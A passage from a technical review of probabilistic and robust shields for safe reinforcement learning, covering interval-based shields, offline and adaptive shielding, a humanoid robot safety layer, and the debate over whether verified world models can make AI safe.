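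RAMPS uses a margin to cover errors in a learned continuous model, and RepairRL replaces logical assumptions that turn out to be false. For finite models with uncertain probabilities, the main tool is an interval around each probability.

### Guarding against the worst case in an interval

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the risk-budget shield of 2025 to environments with unknown probabilities. Their program samples every action in every state and computes an interval for each transition probability. An imaginary opponent then picks the actual probabilities from the intervals, and may pick new ones at every step. The lowest risk that the agent can secure from a state s is

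β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

where β is 1 in a bad state and P ranges over the distributions that fit the intervals. The agent still divides a risk budget among the possible next states, as in the 2025 shield, but the expected budget must now stay within the limit for every such P.

The drone map from the section on exact shields shows the effect. Flying east from cell 1A ends in a crash only if the first move is calm and gusts then push the drone off course on two moves north in a row. If g is the chance of a gust, the risk is (1 − g) · g², which gives the earlier figure of 0.009 for g = 0.1. A shield based on this estimate, with a risk limit of 0.02, allows the move.

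Now suppose the estimate comes from 100 trials of each of the three moves, with ten gusts in each set. The 95% interval for g then runs from 0.049 to 0.176. The worst case is calm air on the first move, which takes the drone to 2A, followed by gusts. The opponent therefore picks 0.049 for the first move and 0.176 for the next two, and the risk is

0.951 × 0.176 × 0.176 ≈ 0.029

The worst-case risk is over the limit, so the robust shield blocks the move. With 1,000 trials of each move and 100 gusts in each set, the interval shrinks to 0.082–0.120, the worst-case risk falls to 0.013, and the shield allows the move again.

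Some of this caution comes from treating the three moves as unrelated. If the designer knows that the wind is the same everywhere, the 300 original trials give one interval of about 0.07 to 0.14. The worst single value of g in that range gives a risk of 0.017, which is within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't use such knowledge when they compute their intervals.

### The theorem and its two probabilities

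Let ψ be the number of transitions in the model and τ the chance that a given interval misses the true value. Then all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if all the intervals are correct, every policy the shield allows breaks the safety rule with probability at most p in the real environment. This is because the opponent can then choose the real probabilities, so the real risk can't exceed the worst case.

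The probability limit p applies to each run, whereas the confidence level applies to the whole shield. At 95% confidence, a designer who builds 100 shields, each from a separate dataset, should expect at most about five to contain a false interval. But a designer normally builds one shield, and if its intervals are wrong, the same error is present in every run.

The intervals don't have to be much wider to give high confidence in the whole model. One of the test environments is a grid with 225 states and five actions. If the designer doesn't know which transitions exist, ψ is 225² × 5 = 253,125, so 95% overall confidence requires a τ of about two in ten million. Each interval is then only two to three times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

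Missing transitions are harder because of the limit on learning from experience described earlier. The designer has to supply a minimum probability for any real transition. If that minimum is 0.01, then with the τ above, an action needs about 1,600 trials, all with the same outcome, before the designer can rule out a different outcome.

The group also proves that the shield isn't needlessly strict. If the program computes β exactly and some technical conditions hold, the best policy the shield allows earns as much as any policy that is safe throughout the intervals. A further theorem bounds the reward lost relative to the best safe policy in the real environment. For undiscounted rewards, that bound depends on how long a run can take to settle, and the general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, this estimate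 is 10¹¹ steps, and the bound guarantees only that the loss can't exceed the whole range of possible rewards. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for describing what happens as the data grows without limit.

### What the experiments found

The experiments cover two versions each of media streaming, the colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Every robust shield the program could build met the required safety level. Shields based on point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required level when the sample size was small to moderate. This is good evidence that ignoring estimation error harms safety even in small environments.

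Most of the safety levels were undemanding. In four of the six environments, the agent was allowed to break the rule in half of its runs. Only ordinary Pac-Man, with a limit of 5%, and one version of the bomb grid, with a limit of 1%, come close to what an operator would want. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs. A policy that fails in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of completing 15 runs without a failure, though averaging over training and three seeds makes the published results steadier than a single measurement.

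Robustness reduces reward and requires more data. With small samples, the robust shields collected less reward than the point-estimate shield, and in slippery Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. As the samples grew, the reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot these differences but give no numbers. For the bomb grid, 20,000 samples of each action in each state come to 22.5 million simulated moves, including moves next to the bombs. A simulator can provide them, but a physical robot would have to take the risks that the shield is supposed to prevent.

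### Shields from recorded data

When new trials are too dangerous or expensive, a designer may have only a log of past runs. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a log. They assume the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions exist, but not the transition probabilities.

This work combines the shield with safe policy improvement methods, which look for a policy at least roughly as good as the one that produced the log. One such method, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the log contains too few examples of an action. Copying is safe only if the old policy was safe, so the combined method uses the shield to remove unsafe actions from the old policy before SPIBB copies it.

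Their theorem resembles the one for robust shielding, but its guarantee applies to each action separately. With a chosen confidence, the agent can still keep its future risk below a threshold θ after every action the shield allows. Small risks can therefore add up over a run, as they can with ordinary probabilistic shields.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, with up to about 118,000 states, and reported both the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs. Shielding helped most when the log was small. In Pac-Man, the largest benchmark, the worst ten runs with a shield did better than the average run without one at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies learned from a small log never reached the goal, with or without a shield, but the shielded policies avoided the holes while the unshielded ones sometimes fell in.

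The guarantee probably explains little of this advantage. Galesloot and colleagues set the width of an interval with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For N examples of an action, the interval extends either side of the estimate by

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the chance of error allowed for that interval. One benchmark consists of random environments with 50 states, four actions and four outcomes per action, which makes 800 transitions. At the 90% overall confidence they chose, δ is 0.000125. SPIBB can start to change the old policy once an action appears more than three times in the log, but with three examples η is 1.27, so the interval covers every possible probability. Getting η down to 0.1 takes 484 examples of every action in every state.

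With a small log, the shield therefore relies mainly on the known map of transitions. When no action meets the threshold, the shield chooses from the actions that come closest. The theorem no longer applies then, because it assumes that a safe enough action always exists. The worst runs do improve, which is useful, but the improvement isn't evidence that the theorem's conditions held.

### Updating the shield during training

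An agent can also collect the data for its own shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) again assume a known map of transitions. Their program re-estimates the probabilities as the agent trains and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

A robust shield can then keep the agent from gathering the data that would show the shield is too cautious. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it, so the agent may never find out that the risk is 12%. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random, which averages five unprotected actions in a 100-step episode. They also test an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of each interval and would allow the action.

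Each experiment was repeated 100 times in five environments. In one of these, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and the rewards closest to the well are the most dangerous to collect. An unshielded agent earned 30.35, but its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that knew the true probabilities reduced the crash rate to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. The robust adaptive shield, which did not know them, had a similar crash rate of 3.9%, but this lack of knowledge reduced the reward by more than half, to 8.27.

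A robust shield didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task where the agent has to avoid another plane, the default robust shield led to policies that were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although it used a threshold of 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and collects data about it. The intervals along that route shrink, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried, and the shield then keeps the agent on it. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%, perhaps because the shield began restricting the agent to the early route sooner.

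This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the default method for computing intervals has no finite-sample guarantee and the shield doesn't count past risk. But it means that assuming the worst is not necessarily the cautious choice when the agent gathers its own data.

### Dynamics that change

Narrow intervals can be a disadvantage when the environment changes. After 1,000 summer trials of each move, the drone's shield uses gust probabilities of 0.082 to 0.120 and allows the flight east from 1A. If the winter gust probability is 0.3, the real risk of that flight is 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, over three times the limit. More summer data would narrow the interval further, but it would still exclude the winter value.

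In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) address changes in quantities the agent can't observe directly, such as friction, mass and gravity. Before training, they fit a set of neural networks to recorded movements. Each network represents one basic pattern of motion, and a weighted sum of the patterns predicts the next state. During a run, the program recalculates the weights from recent movements by solving a small least-squares problem, without retraining.

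Near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action by the predicted distance to the obstacle minus a margin, then picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it executes the action with the highest score.

Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin and adjusts it as new errors come in, to keep the share of misses near a target δ, which Kwon and colleagues set at 2%. Unlike the ordinary version described earlier, it doesn't assume that the next error comes from the same source as past ones.

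Their theorem limits the average share of steps on which the agent breaks the rule, over an infinitely long run, to

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

Here ε̄, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for steps on which the shield has no safe action to choose. If the shield always has a safe action, the limit is δ. With δ at 2%, the agent may still break the rule on 20 of every 1,000 steps. If the shield lacks a safe action 10% of the time, the limit rises to 11.8%. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε̄ in advance.

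An average miss rate also doesn't show when the misses occur. Suppose a robot spends 980 steps on a dry floor and 20 on ice, and its prediction errors exceed the margin on exactly those 20. The miss rate is 2%, as intended, but the margin failed when the robot needed it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each prediction is within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. Adaptive conformal prediction targets a long-run frequency, which is a weaker condition. So the bound is reasonable for tuning a shield, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will cross the first patch of ice safely.

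The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks each, with three training runs per method. In training, five physical parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The final tests had more obstacles and used parameter values outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, balanced reward and violations better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. It increased running time by 5% to 45%.

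Each set of parameters stayed fixed for a whole episode, so the robots never drove from a dry floor onto ice. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the probabilities outside the method's assumptions, particularly where the recorded movements don't cover extreme conditions.

### A humanoid robot among pedestrians

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a safety layer on a physical robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall that weighs about 40 kilograms and has 23 motorised joints. A reinforcement learning policy controls the joints. The safety layer changes only the commanded walking speed and turning rate, 100 times a second.

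This lets the layer use a very simple model, which treats the robot as a point that has a position and a heading and moves exactly as commanded. The real robot deviates from its commands, so a neural network learns these deviations from about six minutes of recorded walking. The network outputs a range of likely deviations, which the layer uses to correct the command and to decide how far to stay from obstacles.

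The safety condition is the one-step barrier condition described earlier, but applied to an average: the expected value of h, the distance from danger, must be at least α times its current value after the next step. The chance of entering the unsafe region within K steps is then at most

e^(m/δ) · (σ²K / w)^(w/δ²)

where m = αᴷ · h(start) and w = mδ + σ²K. Here σ² bounds the variance of h at each step, and δ bounds how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. For K = 10, h(start) = 10, δ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the bound is about 64% with α = 0.8 and 4% with α = 0.9. An operator can therefore choose a risk level and let the program find α.

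The bound grows with the length of the run because the risks of successive periods add up. In the simulated tests, a run lasted 2,000 steps, or 200 periods of K = 10 steps. A limit of 4% per period therefore gives a bound of 800% for the whole run, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway. Keeping the total at 5% would require a limit of 0.025% per period.

Over 100 simulated runs, the violation rate stayed well below the chosen limit. But this rate is the share of all steps spent in violation, whereas the theorem limits the chance of any violation within a period. A run with one 20-step collision would have a violation rate of only 1%, so this measure makes the method look safer than a count of failed runs would.

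On the real robot, the researchers tested walking past one or several fixed obstacles, with both the manufacturer's controller and their own. The robot hit an obstacle when it followed the planned path without a filter. With an ordinary barrier function, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, while with the new layer it got past without contact. Outdoors, a person steered the robot towards pedestrians with a joystick, or left it standing until people came too close, and the layer kept it clear of them.

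The hardware tests by Yang and colleagues show that the layer runs fast enough on board and can work with real sensors and a controller it has no information about. They don't establish a failure rate, because the researchers describe the results and show them on video but don't state how many trials they ran or how many failed. Showing with 95% confidence that collisions occur in fewer than 1% of runs would take about 300 consecutive runs without one. The theorem for obstacles also covers only a single obstacle, so the tests with several went beyond the proof.

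The robot finds obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner, and software groups the returned points into objects. Laser beams can pass through a glass door, so the software leaves the door off the list of obstacles and h is calculated without it. The robot could then walk into the glass even though every condition in the proof appeared to hold. A second kind of sensor might prevent this, but six more minutes of walking data wouldn't.

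### Can a verified world model make AI safe?

The same question divides researchers who want proofs for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of its effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. A shield has the same three parts on a small scale.

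A proof is attractive because it covers cases nobody has tested, and people can check it without trusting the system that produced it. The world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. Andrew Dickson disputes this in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that strong proofs about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than anyone has, and that realistic proofs will cover only rough approximations over short periods.

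The 2026 work on shielding supports the proposal on one point, that a model can be useful for safety without being exact. With robust shields, a proof can hold even when the exact probabilities are unknown, and a designer can calculate how much data the proof requires. The humanoid tests show that a crude model can be enough to constrain a controller too complicated to analyse, if the rule concerns something simple such as distance.

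The critics still have the stronger argument on Dickson's main point. The largest safety model in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust tests has 4,950 states, and someone had to choose them. Intervals can allow for wrong numbers in a model, but not for states the designer left out. The humanoid's model, for example, includes the robot's position and heading but not its posture, so it can't represent the robot falling on a pedestrian.

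Defenders can reply that engineers already rely on proofs about incomplete models and use tests, spare sensors and wide margins to cover what the models leave out. This defence is fair for a drone or a warehouse robot, where the designer can list most of the dangers and a failure does limited damage. It is weaker for a system that acts through people, software and markets, because listing the possible effects is then the hardest part, and the proof does not reveal effects missing from the list.
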